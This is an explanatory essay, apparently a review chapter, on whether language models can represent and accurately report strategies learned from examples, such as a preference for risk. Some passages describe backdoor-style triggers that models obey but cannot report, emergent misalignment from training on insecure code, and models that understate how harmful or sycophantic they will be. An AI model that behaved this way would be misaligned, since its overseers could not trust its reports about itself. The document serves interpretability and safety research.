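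A study of French-speaking children found a stage between using a grammatical rule and being able to explain it. By four or five, the children were starting to choose the right article for a noun. Later they began to stop partway through a phrase to correct themselves. Only later still could they explain a choice, as when an eight-year-old said she had used "the book" because there was only one book among the objects. Karmiloff-Smith inferred that knowledge becomes more accessible before anyone can talk about it. *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription* (Brook, 1998) describes a version of her theory in which knowledge is first implicit (level I), then available to other processes though the child cannot verbalise it (E1), and finally conscious and possibly verbalisable (E2/3). The self-corrections are good evidence that some process was monitoring the children's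 speech, but weaker evidence for a new representation of the grammatical rule, since a separate habit of noticing wrong-sounding phrases could also produce them.

Drawing tests more directly what a child can do with a skill. Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a person "that does not exist". Those aged four to six changed the size or shape of a body part but drew the parts in their usual order. Those aged eight to ten moved parts around and borrowed from other categories, producing figures that were half human and half animal. To check whether the younger children merely lacked the idea, she asked eight of them to draw a person with two heads. Seven laboriously drew a separate body, arms and legs for each head. They understood the request but apparently could not separate drawing a head from the rest of their routine for drawing a person.

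Karmiloff-Smith thought that success rather than failure triggers redescription, and that the child keeps the original skill alongside the new representation. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, explained the same drawings differently. An imaginary child called Paloma already knows what legs and heads are, and gains a process that can use these concepts to find where her drawing routine divides into parts and then leave out a leg. This account is simpler because it needs no new representation. But Abrahamsen acknowledges that a general-purpose process ought to bring flexibility to many skills at once, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that each skill develops on its own timetable.

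The two accounts predict different things about a gambling model that can describe itself. If the model has redescribed its strategy in a second representation, damage to the part that makes choices could leave the description intact. If a new process draws on the old state, the same damage should impair both the choices and the description.

### Why simple networks seemed to stop at mastery

In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that the neural networks of their day modelled only the first stage of this development. Learning in such a network, they wrote, ends with representations that stay implicit in its functioning, while a child goes on to redescribe them. One of their examples was a network by James McClelland that predicted which side of a balance scale would go down. As it learned, it passed through phases like those of children, basing its answers at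 first only on the weights and later also on their distances from the centre. In *Representational Redescription* (2021), McClelland recalls Karmiloff-Smith telling him that he had dealt with implicit knowledge but left out redescription, which she considered more important. He writes that the claim about standard networks "seems correct".

Their reason was that a network interweaves everything it knows about a task, which makes it hard to use one part without the rest. They suggested copying a trained network and removing the copy's least relevant units. The copy might then be easier to adapt to new uses, while the original continued to do its job. Abrahamsen found this the most original idea in their paper but could not think of two tasks for which copying a whole network would obviously help.

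Brook tried another design, a network that adds units as it learns. He trained it to count, then tested whether this helped it compare the sizes of small series. It helped somewhat, but his companion study of networks learning artificial grammars suggested that such transfer depended on perceptual similarity between the tasks. Similarly, if the gambling model's habits carried over from lotteries to careers only when both appeared as a choice between "A" and "B", the shared format might be responsible.

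McClelland also describes later work with Andrew Lampinen in which a pattern of activity in one part of a system sets the connection weights of another network. The pattern describes what that network does, and yet another network can transform it. After learning to turn a winning strategy into a losing one for some games, the system could do the same for other games. This system is much more flexible than a balance-scale network, but McClelland points out that Lampinen set up the redescription, whereas Karmiloff-Smith's learner redescribes its own knowledge. Similarly, a steering vector that researchers extract from the gambling model makes a strategy easy for them to manipulate without giving the model any access to it.

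Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had in mind small networks, each trained for one task. A modern language model uses the same weights to choose between gambles, predict what a gambler will do and define the word "risk", so their claim doesn't settle what such a model can do. When the model learns a strategy from examples, many other processes in the network could in principle use that strategy, and the network has already learned language.

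### What labels add

The words matter because of a disagreement about where redescription comes from. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought human language was more likely a product of the ability to redescribe than its source. Dennett's *Learning and Labeling* (1993) suggested that the dependence might run largely the other way. A mother tells her child "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and the child begins to repeat the words, near the stove and elsewhere, with little idea of what they mean. Dennett called this habit semi-understood self-commentary. It makes the words familiar, and their familiarity makes them usable as labels.

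Dennett compared a label to the check mark that someone puts on each shoebox while searching thousands of them for a key. Instead of remembering which boxes they have opened, the person only has to look for the mark. The mark must be distinctive, because a faint smudge or a dented corner could have been there already. A word attached to an experience has the same advantage, and it can also become an object of attention itself, as a photograph lets a scientist study a brief event at leisure. Dennett thought that an animal without labels can be expert at something and still be unable to think about it. A polar bear, for example, can deal with snow in ways that a lion cannot, but it cannot wonder what snow is.

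Dennett offered this as speculation, and he conceded that children may have an innate tendency to label things internally. Karmiloff-Smith's intermediate stage also seems to count against the strongest form of his view, because children corrected their articles before they could explain them. He would reply that these children were already acquiring a language, which might have indirectly supported the process.

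In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, a child masters balancing and later finds words for it. A language model has the words first. The gambling model had learned the word "risk-seeking", with all its associations, before fine-tuning made it favor risk, so it only needs to connect that word with its new disposition. That might make self-description much easier for it than for a child. But a network with so many words can also attach the wrong one, or repeat a suitable one with no more understanding than the child at the stove.

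### Conditions for an explicit self-model

These accounts suggest five conditions, which ask progressively more of the gambling model.

1. Common cause: one internal state contributes to its risky choices about money, careers and mountain routes alike.
2. Separability from particular outputs: the model can activate a representation of its strategy without choosing a gamble, and keeps that representation when it chooses cautiously on request.
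3. Reuse by other processes: the model draws on the same representation for other tasks, such as predicting its choice in an unfamiliar gamble or reasoning about the bank's policy.
4. Attribution to oneself: the representation marks the strategy as the model's own, so that it affects conclusions about the model and not about the reckless investor.
5. Grounded use in reports: the model's description of its attitude to risk depends causally on the state it describes, so that a change in the state would change the description.

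Separability, reuse and self-attribution make up the explicit self-model. A common cause links the self-model to a single mechanism behind the behaviour, and grounded reports let other people learn about that mechanism by asking the network. The conditions do not follow a strict order. For example, a network could represent itself in detail as cautious, use that representation in reasoning and planning, and still gamble at every opportunity.

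Davies required a common cause for tacit knowledge, but Dummett and Kirsh do not mention causes in their tests for explicit knowledge. This seems reasonable, because someone who learns from her friends that she interrupts people knows this about herself explicitly, even if she interrupts for a dozen unrelated reasons. A gambling model with many separate risky habits could likewise represent its overall tendency. The representation would be wrong only if it represented that tendency as a single mechanism.

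People disagree about what separability requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn would require a symbol with its own internal structure. Clark and Clapin would reject any requirement for a distinct physical vehicle, and would be satisfied if the model could use the information separately from its gambling. The condition here requires only that separate use. The children who drew two bodies for two heads would fail a version of it, because they could not use part of their drawing routine without running the rest.

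Steiner would reject reuse as a condition of explicit representation, since a state can represent something for a single process. Cummins and Stich would require reuse at least in inference. Dienes and Perner put the most weight on self-attribution and hold that the most explicit knowledge also represents the self and its attitude. Stich's and Kirsh's tests apply to knowledge of any subject, so neither requires self-attribution. But a model without it could represent risk-taking in detail and never apply the idea to its own choices.

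Karmiloff-Smith, Ryle and Dennett would each question the demand for grounded reports. Karmiloff-Smith would deny that explicit knowledge always needs a report, since knowledge at her E1 level is explicit without one. Ryle thought that people learn about their own dispositions much as they learn about other people's, by noticing what they do, so he would see no need for a report to come from an inner state by a special route. In his wider philosophy, according to *The Many Problems of Representation*, Dennett holds that there is no fact of the matter about what a representation means, and that even the thoughts people seem to find in themselves are interpretations. He could accept an experiment showing that a report changes when researchers alter some state, but he would not conclude that the report had captured the state's one true meaning, because he would deny that it had one.

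A model could have an explicit self-model without talking about itself, because the first four conditions don't require speech. Suppose its developers had trained it never to discuss its preferences. It might still turn down the job at the bank that bars risk-takers, or set itself a spending limit before entering a simulated casino. If it did these things because it represented its own taste for risk, that representation would be just as explicit as if the model could discuss it.

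Speech is not sufficient either. Developers could train a cautious model to answer "I am risk-seeking" whenever the words "attitude to risk" appear, and it would pass Dummett's test as literally stated. They could train the gambling model the same way, and its answer would then be true. But both models would be responding to the wording of the question, and the gambling model would give the same answer even if researchers removed whatever caused its gambling.

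## Can language models describe strategies they learned only from examples?

The answer "I take risks" is weak evidence of self-knowledge if the model's training data or prompt could have supplied it. In a stricter test, the model is trained on examples that never state the strategy, then asked about the strategy with none of those examples in the prompt. Correct answers would require *out-of-context reasoning*, which means using or stating something that many training examples only implied.

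### From descriptions to behaviour, and from examples to descriptions

Early experiments tested the reverse, whether a model trained on a description of a behaviour could produce that behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, was described as answering in German, but the training data contained no replies from it. The researchers then asked the model, in English, how Pangolin would answer a question about the weather, and counted a reply in German as a success.

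GPT-3 got almost nothing right when the training data repeated each description in the same words. It did much better when the data contained 300 rewordings of each description, and larger models outperformed smaller ones. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made Pangolin, so the model had to combine facts from two documents, which it sometimes did.

Berglund and colleagues wanted to predict when a model might recognise a safety test after being trained on documents about such tests. They argued that the model would also need to apply the documents to itself. They imagined the actor Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model that has information about risk-takers may not identify itself as one.

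In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on short Python programs, each showing what one randomly named function returned for one input. A program might show that the function "rkadzu" returns 6 for the input 19. This fits both "subtract 13" and "divide by three and round down", so the rule can be identified only by combining many programs. When asked what a function computed, the model could write a correct definition for most of the simpler ones, although its training included no definitions. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition.

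A model might write "x + 14" by luck, so the baseline was how often the same definition came up when models were asked about the other functions. The fine-tuned models beat this baseline. In another task, the training data gave distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337", and models could name such places 56% of the time on average. The data left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres, so a model couldn't succeed just by noticing a close neighbour.

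GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them. This suggests that the fine-tuned models probably learned the rule, or something equivalent, during training, rather than recalling memorised examples and working out the rule when asked a question.

Models did worse when the hidden rule had no name. In one task, they learned to produce outputs from either of two functions, with no label for the pair. They learned the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly, though better than the baseline, at picking the two functions from a list of five. Strategies may be hard for models to describe for the same reason, since the gambling model's training data doesn't name its preference for risk either.

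In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) froze a small Gemma model, added a new word to its vocabulary, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. Depending on its training, using the word in a request could produce a single-sentence answer, flattery, or a deliberately wrong answer. The model could often explain what the word meant, although its training contained no explanations.

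The researchers checked each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring how much of the trained behaviour came back. Averaged over seven behaviours, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples, and the model's own explanation closed 83%. However, for a word that made the model overuse "like", the explanation closed only 32%.

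This test can also confirm a description that looks wrong. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. A person grading descriptions by their ordinary meaning would have marked this as a mistake, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from about 43 sentences to 16.

Only the numbers representing the new word changed, so both the behaviour and the explanation had to depend on them. But the researchers built this shared dependence into the design, much as a rank-1 adapter forces everything through one number. The model was also explaining what a word means as an instruction, rather than describing a habit of its own.

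### Asking models about their own habits

Betley and colleagues applied the same approach to habits in 2025. They fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour, including risky choices and code with security flaws, and then asked the models about themselves. The models could often describe the tendency they had acquired. Betley and colleagues called this ability *behavioural self-awareness*. A very small change to a model can produce it; Bozoukov and colleagues used a single rank-1 adapter. But *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes it as unreliable in models that haven't been trained to describe themselves.

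Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that the model can't have learned these reports from a training sentence such as "GPT-4o is risk-seeking", because it was trained only on examples of behaviour. They see two remaining explanations. The model may have some access to its tendency to take risks, or the training that made it take risks may also have made it describe itself as a risk-taker. In the second case, the description could be true without depending on whatever causes the risk-taking.

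A follow-up study, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), tested whether models' self-descriptions change when their behaviour changes back. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on the insecure code from Betley's group. Such narrow training can make a model broadly harmful, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse this effect.

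At each stage they measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to rate themselves. One of their four question formats resembles the test with the bank that bars risk-takers. The model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, depending on which of two traits it had, such as being harmless or harmful. To choose the right language, it had to assess itself without stating the result.

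Self-ratings broadly followed behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia averaged 0.71 for harmful replies and 0.62 for self-rated harm. Those trained on insecure code averaged 0.39 and 0.36. Across all 15 models, including the originals and the retrained ones, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. The trivia training data contained false answers, not harmful ones, so those models were describing a tendency that had spread well beyond their examples.

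The two measures then diverged after retraining. In the trivia models, harmful replies fell only to 0.43, while self-rated harm fell to 0.14. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models, which remained fairly harmful but no longer rated themselves that way. Part of it may come from the scoring, which counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. A model that was now only occasionally harmful could therefore score badly and still be roughly right to call itself harmless. A simpler explanation also fits the result, which is that retraining changed the models' self-descriptions more than their behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to describe itself as misaligned in the same way it learns any other behaviour.

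### Preferences drawn at random

Broad labels such as "risk-seeking" and "harmful" are fairly easy to guess because a model has few alternatives to choose from. Plunkett and colleagues asked for something much harder to guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make decisions on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. Each character's options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for the condos, and the researchers randomly assigned each attribute a weight between −100 and +100.

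Each character chose the option with the higher weighted sum of attribute values. If an option has attribute values *o*₁ to *o*₅, scaled to be comparable, and the character's weights are *ω*₁ to *ω*₅, the option's score is *ω*₁*o*₁ + … + *ω*₅*o*₅. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −60 for ceiling height and +20 for natural light, and two condos are equal on the other attributes. The first, with values of 0.9 and 0.5, scores −44, and the second, with 0.2 and 0.1, scores −10, so Macbeth picks the second because its ceiling is lower, even though it is darker.

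The models saw 50 such choices for each character, without the weights. The researchers then gave each model new pairs of options and used its decisions to estimate the weights it had learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate contexts, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing as Macbeth or another character. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively.

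Random weights matter because a model could otherwise guess many of the answers from common sense. Most people like high ceilings, so if Macbeth did too, a model could report his preference correctly by describing an ordinary buyer. With random weights, he is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so knowing what ordinary buyers want doesn't help the model guess.

Fine-tuning did not install the weights perfectly, so a model might have kept some of its ordinary preferences and used common sense to predict them. To check this, the researchers put the same questions to the original models. The original models' answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' learned weights at only 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini, far too little to explain the result.

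The design also rules out copying from the prompt, because none of the model's choices were in the context when it gave a report. The models could not have been repeating training text either, because the weights never appeared in it. The reports must therefore come from something that fine-tuning changed inside the models.

It is less clear whether the reports depend on the states that drive the choices. Plunkett and colleagues did not test this, and they note that fine-tuning might have produced accurate reports as a side effect. The reports would then be like correct rules printed on the cover of Davies's List, where erasing the entries would leave the rules unchanged.

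The experiment also reveals little about whether the model attributes the preferences to itself. The prompts told the model to imagine that it was Macbeth, so an accurate report described a part the model had learned to play. One model held 100 sets of preferences and could keep them apart well enough to report them, but it could do so without treating any of them as its own, as an actor can explain a character's motives.

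Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the weights more accurately. They gave the models the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the groups. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. Since the test characters had their own random weights, the models could not have reached these correlations by memorising the training answers.

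The improvement carried over to preferences that nobody had installed. Plunkett and colleagues added 100 more characters and let the models choose for them however they liked, for example between two cereals on behalf of Jean Valjean. Training on reports raised the accuracy of reports about these choices from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. However, the weights behind these choices were not random, so a model's idea of what Jean Valjean would want could guide both its choices and its reports. The training might therefore have taught it to put common sense into numbers more accurately. The study tested only reports about choices of this kind.

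### When reports and behaviour come apart

Plunkett and colleagues kept choices and reports in separate contexts. When both occur in one conversation, whichever comes first can influence the other. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured this influence. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about a specific behaviour and then tested that behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The tasks covered honesty about confidence, sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), risk-taking in a card game, and implicit bias. They did not instruct the models to be consistent.

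Each model was tested under 54 combinations of settings and instructions. The first two columns of figures below give the correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour across these combinations. The last column shows how closely each model's behaviour matched between the two types of conversation.

| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
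|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between report and behaviour disappeared when the models could no longer see the questionnaire. Their answers were still fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two types of conversation, but their behaviour was not. The questionnaire had apparently worked as an instruction, in that models tended to adopt a policy they had just rated.

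The link for honesty mostly survived, so honesty is the best candidate here for a case where the report and the behaviour share a source. Oddly, when a model stated a stronger intention to avoid implicit bias, it later made more stereotyped choices, even in a separate conversation. An observer who knew about this pattern could use the report to predict the behaviour, but the report would not be faithful, because it describes the opposite of what the model does.

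These averages also hide large differences between models. With all tasks pooled, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports steadier but did not restore the link in any of the other nine. The link also depended on the kind of question. General personality questionnaires, with items such as being "someone who is cautious", did not predict behaviour even within one conversation.

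Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found an even weaker link for behaviour that no one had recently trained into the models. They asked 12 models to predict how often they would do certain things in various situations, such as abandoning a correct answer on a particular subject when a user pushed back. Predictions based on a description of the situation had a correlation of 0.04 with actual behaviour. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, though the improvement may not have come from self-knowledge. The models also understated how often they would behave harmfully. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in to pushback on any subject.

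Blandfort and Pawar tested a different kind of knowledge from the fine-tuning experiments, so the results don't contradict each other. The gambling model takes the risky option almost everywhere, so one general description covers its choices. To score well on Blandfort and Pawar's test, a model has to know in which situations it is more likely to misbehave. Someone may know that they interrupt people without knowing whether they do it more at work or at home. But the understated rates show that the models often got the general tendency wrong as well.

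Asking a model about its internal state can change that state, even if the question doesn't affect the model's behaviour. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations, and used probes to track the same states in the models' activations. Where ratings and probe readings were positively related, readings taken before the question explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings, and readings taken after it explained about 14%. Asking for a rating shifted the probe readings a great deal, and asking about the length of the model's last reply shifted them just as much.

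The probes may have picked up the emotional tone of the text rather than a state of the model. The finding also applies more to passing states than to lasting strategies, since a question can change a model's activations but not its weights. Still, if a researcher asks the gambling model mid-game how bold it feels, the answer may mostly reflect the effect of the question.

Comparing a model's answers about itself with its behaviour cannot show whether the two have a common cause. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore added the same steering vector to a model's internal activations while it filled in a questionnaire and while it played a gambling game. They tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Vectors made from descriptions of a risk-taking personality changed the questionnaire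 answers in 31 of 40 tests but the gambling in none. Vectors made from a model's own risky and cautious choices changed the gambling in all 16 tests and had little effect on the answers.

By combining a vector of each kind, the researchers could push reports and behaviour in the same direction or in opposite directions. When they tried to make the two conflict, they succeeded in 69 to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. For example, a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks. So when these models describe themselves accurately, it could easily be because two separate processes happen to agree.

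None of the four models had been fine-tuned on risky choices, however. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that such training may strengthen an initially weak connection between a model's choices and its descriptions of itself, which would explain why Betley's models described themselves correctly. If so, the gambling model should contain a link between the two that the original model lacks.

<!-- Note for the editor: I did not use S10 (Betley et al., ICLR version). The tool refused that paper and said not to look for it under another address, and S10 is the same paper at another address. I also left out the LessWrong post, which reprints its abstract and introduction. Betley et al. therefore appear only as other works describe them, and the word-game, persona and trigger results asked for in the brief are missing. Adding them would need clearance to use the paper. -->

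## Does one internal representation serve both the behaviour and the description?

If training on risky choices links a model's gambling to its self-descriptions, both might rely on a single internal state. To test this, researchers have to change that state directly and measure the effect on more than one task.

### The reuse test

Suppose researchers have found a state in the gambling model that makes it take the 5% chance of $100. They then change that state while the model does a different task, such as describing its attitude to risk. If the state represents a taste for risk, strengthening it should make the model describe itself as more willing to take risks, and weakening it should do the opposite. That result would be evidence of *cross-task reuse*, the third condition for an explicit self-model.

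The result means little unless researchers take some precautions. They have to select the state only by its role in choosing, because a state also tuned on self-descriptions would be bound to affect them. They should predict the direction of the change, since almost any large disturbance changes something. An equally strong push in a random direction should not have the same effect, and answers to unrelated questions should stay the same, as in the lesion test. The two tasks also have to be really different, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

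Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, ran a version of this test on Gemma 2 9B without fine-tuning it. They had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100 at varying odds. Each new round paired the gamble the model had just chosen with a new one, so the gambles it favoured came up most often. They then found the weighted sum of activations that best predicted how much the model favoured each gamble, and used the weights as a steering vector.

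Adding the vector made the model take more risks, and subtracting it made the model take fewer. Vectors obtained in this way also changed how the model rated and wrote about the riskiness of 150 real-world activities, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses. When steered towards risk, the model more often used phrases like "slightly risky" and "a minor offense". One would expect this change from a bolder attitude, whereas a vector that only made the topic of risk more prominent should have made the model write about danger more.

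However, the experiment doesn't show that a single state affected the model's choices, ratings and writing. Zhu and colleagues calculated a separate vector for each layer. The vector at layer 39 had the most effect on choices, and the one at layer 8 had the most effect on ratings. The researchers steered the writing at the final layer. They also didn't ask the model about itself in any of the tasks.

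### Information that a network holds but does not use

Training a probe to read "risk-seeking" from the gambling model's activations would not show whether the model uses that information. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that nothing later in the network uses. Fine-tuning could similarly leave a mark in the activations that a probe detects perfectly but that has no effect on the model's choices or its answers.

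*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and measuring how much performance dropped. The study examined whether BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, relies on properties such as a word's part of speech to do so. How accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model relied on it.

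*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features that match an existing truth probe with those that affect a model's answers. The model, Gemma 2 9B, judged factual statements true or false under instructions to deceive. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

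Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading much more than removing the shared features did. The probe was still a useful guide, since chance would have put fewer than one feature on both lists, but most of what it measured had little to do with the model's answers.

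Probes can also miss information that a network uses, as the first probes of the Othello network did. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes could recover little about the count from the activations at the objects' positions, yet replacing those activations changed the network's answer. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the activations at these positions, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

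*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's philosophical proposal that a pattern of activity represents something for a particular task only if the system uses that information to perform it. The paper objects that tying representation to one task makes claims about representation less general. For self-models, though, this is helpful because a state can then represent risk for the task of choosing but not for the task of describing. The reuse test applies Harding's requirement to the same state twice, once for each task.

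### A chess network that plays safe

A network that cannot produce language can also reuse a representation, and among such networks, the representations of chess networks are the best studied. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network can play strongly without searching through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined this network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. The best line in each puzzle was at least three moves long, beginning with Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move.

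Jenner et al. (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, slightly altered chess positions, then copied activations from each altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, doing this at the square where Leela's second move would land cut the probability of the correct first move, for example from 50% to 13%. Most other squares had far less effect. A probe could also identify the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The network therefore holds and uses information about its second move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, although this varied greatly with the position.

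However, a coming move is a fact about the game, not about how Leela plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The winning move was usually part of a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

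Leela does have a "play safe" strategy, and it can override a win that the network has already found. Nothing in these experiments suggests that Leela represents this strategy. Its caution seems much like the early queen in Dennett's example. Sandmann and colleagues built their steering direction using safety measures from another chess program. This shows that they could control the preference, but not that the network has a variable for it. In 63% of the abandoned puzzles, the winning move still led until the last processing step, so whatever overrode it came too late for much else in the network to use.

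A reuse test could show whether one representation serves both the behaviour and the description. If Leela represented its own caution, changing that representation should affect the moves it predicts for itself later in a line, but not the moves it predicts for its opponent.

### One vector for choosing and describing

Wang and colleagues came closest to running the reuse test on a model like the gambling model. They trained their risky and safe models with adapters in either every layer or just one. For this task, a single adapter near layer 22 worked as well as the full set, which made it easier to see what training had added.

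An adapter could add a different vector at every token. To test whether this one did, the researchers recorded its output at the last 20 tokens of a training example about a gamble and the last 20 tokens of a passage about Admiral Nelson's 1805 naval campaign. They compared all 780 pairs of outputs by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly every pair had a similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding multiples of almost the same vector in both texts.

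These adapters had rank 64, which left room for 64 directions, so their design did not force this result, as a rank of 1 would have.

Wang and colleagues then tried to replace the adapter with one fixed vector. In some experiments they extracted the vector from the adapter's outputs. They report this in most detail for the task of describing hidden Python functions, where the extracted vectors matched the adapters in early layers but gave less consistent results. In other experiments they froze the whole network and trained a vector from scratch until the model made the desired choices. With this vector added, the model identified itself as risky or safe as reliably as the fine-tuned model did.

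This experiment meets the most important requirement of the reuse test, because the researchers trained the vector only on choices and it changed the self-descriptions too. The vector is the same for every gamble, so it cannot indicate which option is risky. If it makes the model choose A in one gamble and B in the next, the original model must already have been able to distinguish risky options from safe ones, and the vector only has to turn that distinction into a preference.

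Wang and colleagues similarly propose, in what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis", that the original model already has a general representation of the concept, which it uses for many purposes, and that training activates it. As a further check, they looked for the words in the model's vocabulary that best matched the vector from an adapter trained on safe choices. The top ten included "cautious" and words for reducing or lowering in several languages, along with "clarinet". The vectors for cities and functions had no such recognisable matches.

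One of their results fits the hypothesis less well. When they retrained the vector for the same Python function from different random starting points, the resulting vectors had low similarity to one another. The vectors also had little in common with the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations for the function's real name and for its code name. If training found one existing representation, it should presumably have produced much the same vector each time.

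Dissimilar vectors can still work through the same circuits. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared several methods of making vectors that control whether a model refuses a request. At the same layer, the different vectors acted through interchangeable circuits. They could also set 85 to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and some of the entries that mattered were the same across methods. Two vectors may therefore look unrelated because they differ mainly in entries that have little effect.

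Nobody has shown that this explains the vectors for functions, and Wang and colleagues reported the low similarity for functions, not for risk. The low similarity is stronger evidence against the idea that training finds one particular vector than against the idea that many vectors can reach the same concept.

### A trigger the model could obey but not report

In another task, Wang and colleagues trained the model to take risks when the prompt contained a certain trigger and to avoid them otherwise. The model's accuracy was near 100% on examples it had not seen. But it did worse than the original model on questions testing whether it could report having such a trigger.

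Full adapters failed in the same way, so the failure did not come from using a single vector. Wang and colleagues note that Betley's group had better results on this task, so some models can apparently report conditional habits. The model Wang and colleagues used is still a good example of an implicit policy, because it followed the strategy almost perfectly but could not describe it.

Surprisingly, a vector added to every prompt can produce behaviour that depends on a trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens through *attention*, the process by which each token draws information from earlier tokens. The vector may change what the last token draws on, so that it picks up information from the trigger if there is one, and that information may happen to push the model towards risk. When they restored the original model's settings for what the last token draws on in every layer,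 the trigger stopped working. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

The failure makes more sense if the model's self-descriptions come from general concepts. The model probably never needed to represent the combination "risky when the trigger appears, and otherwise safe", and activating the concept of risk does not specify when the model is risky. A representation of the strategy itself should have included the trigger, which is part of the strategy. The models in Treutlein's experiments had similar trouble describing an unnamed pair of functions.

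### Does each strategy have its own vector?

Besides repeating these experiments with risky lotteries, Bozoukov and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws and to play a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a target word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it. They used a rank-1 adapter in a single layer, then tried to replace it with one vector, which they either extracted from the adapter's effects or trained directly. The figures below show the proportion of answers that correctly described the trained habit.

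| | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Rank-32 adapters, all layers | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky lotteries | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Word game, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Word game, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The smallest possible adapter did about as well as the large ones on lotteries and code, and somewhat worse on the word game. A single vector then recovered most or all of its effect. This is less striking than the same finding with Wang's rank-64 adapters, because those could add more than one direction. The main new findings are that the added amount doesn't need to vary with the prompt, and that this holds for habits other than risk-taking. The figures also cover only what the models wrote about themselves, so they don't show whether a model steered by the extracted vector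 wrote insecure code or won the word game.

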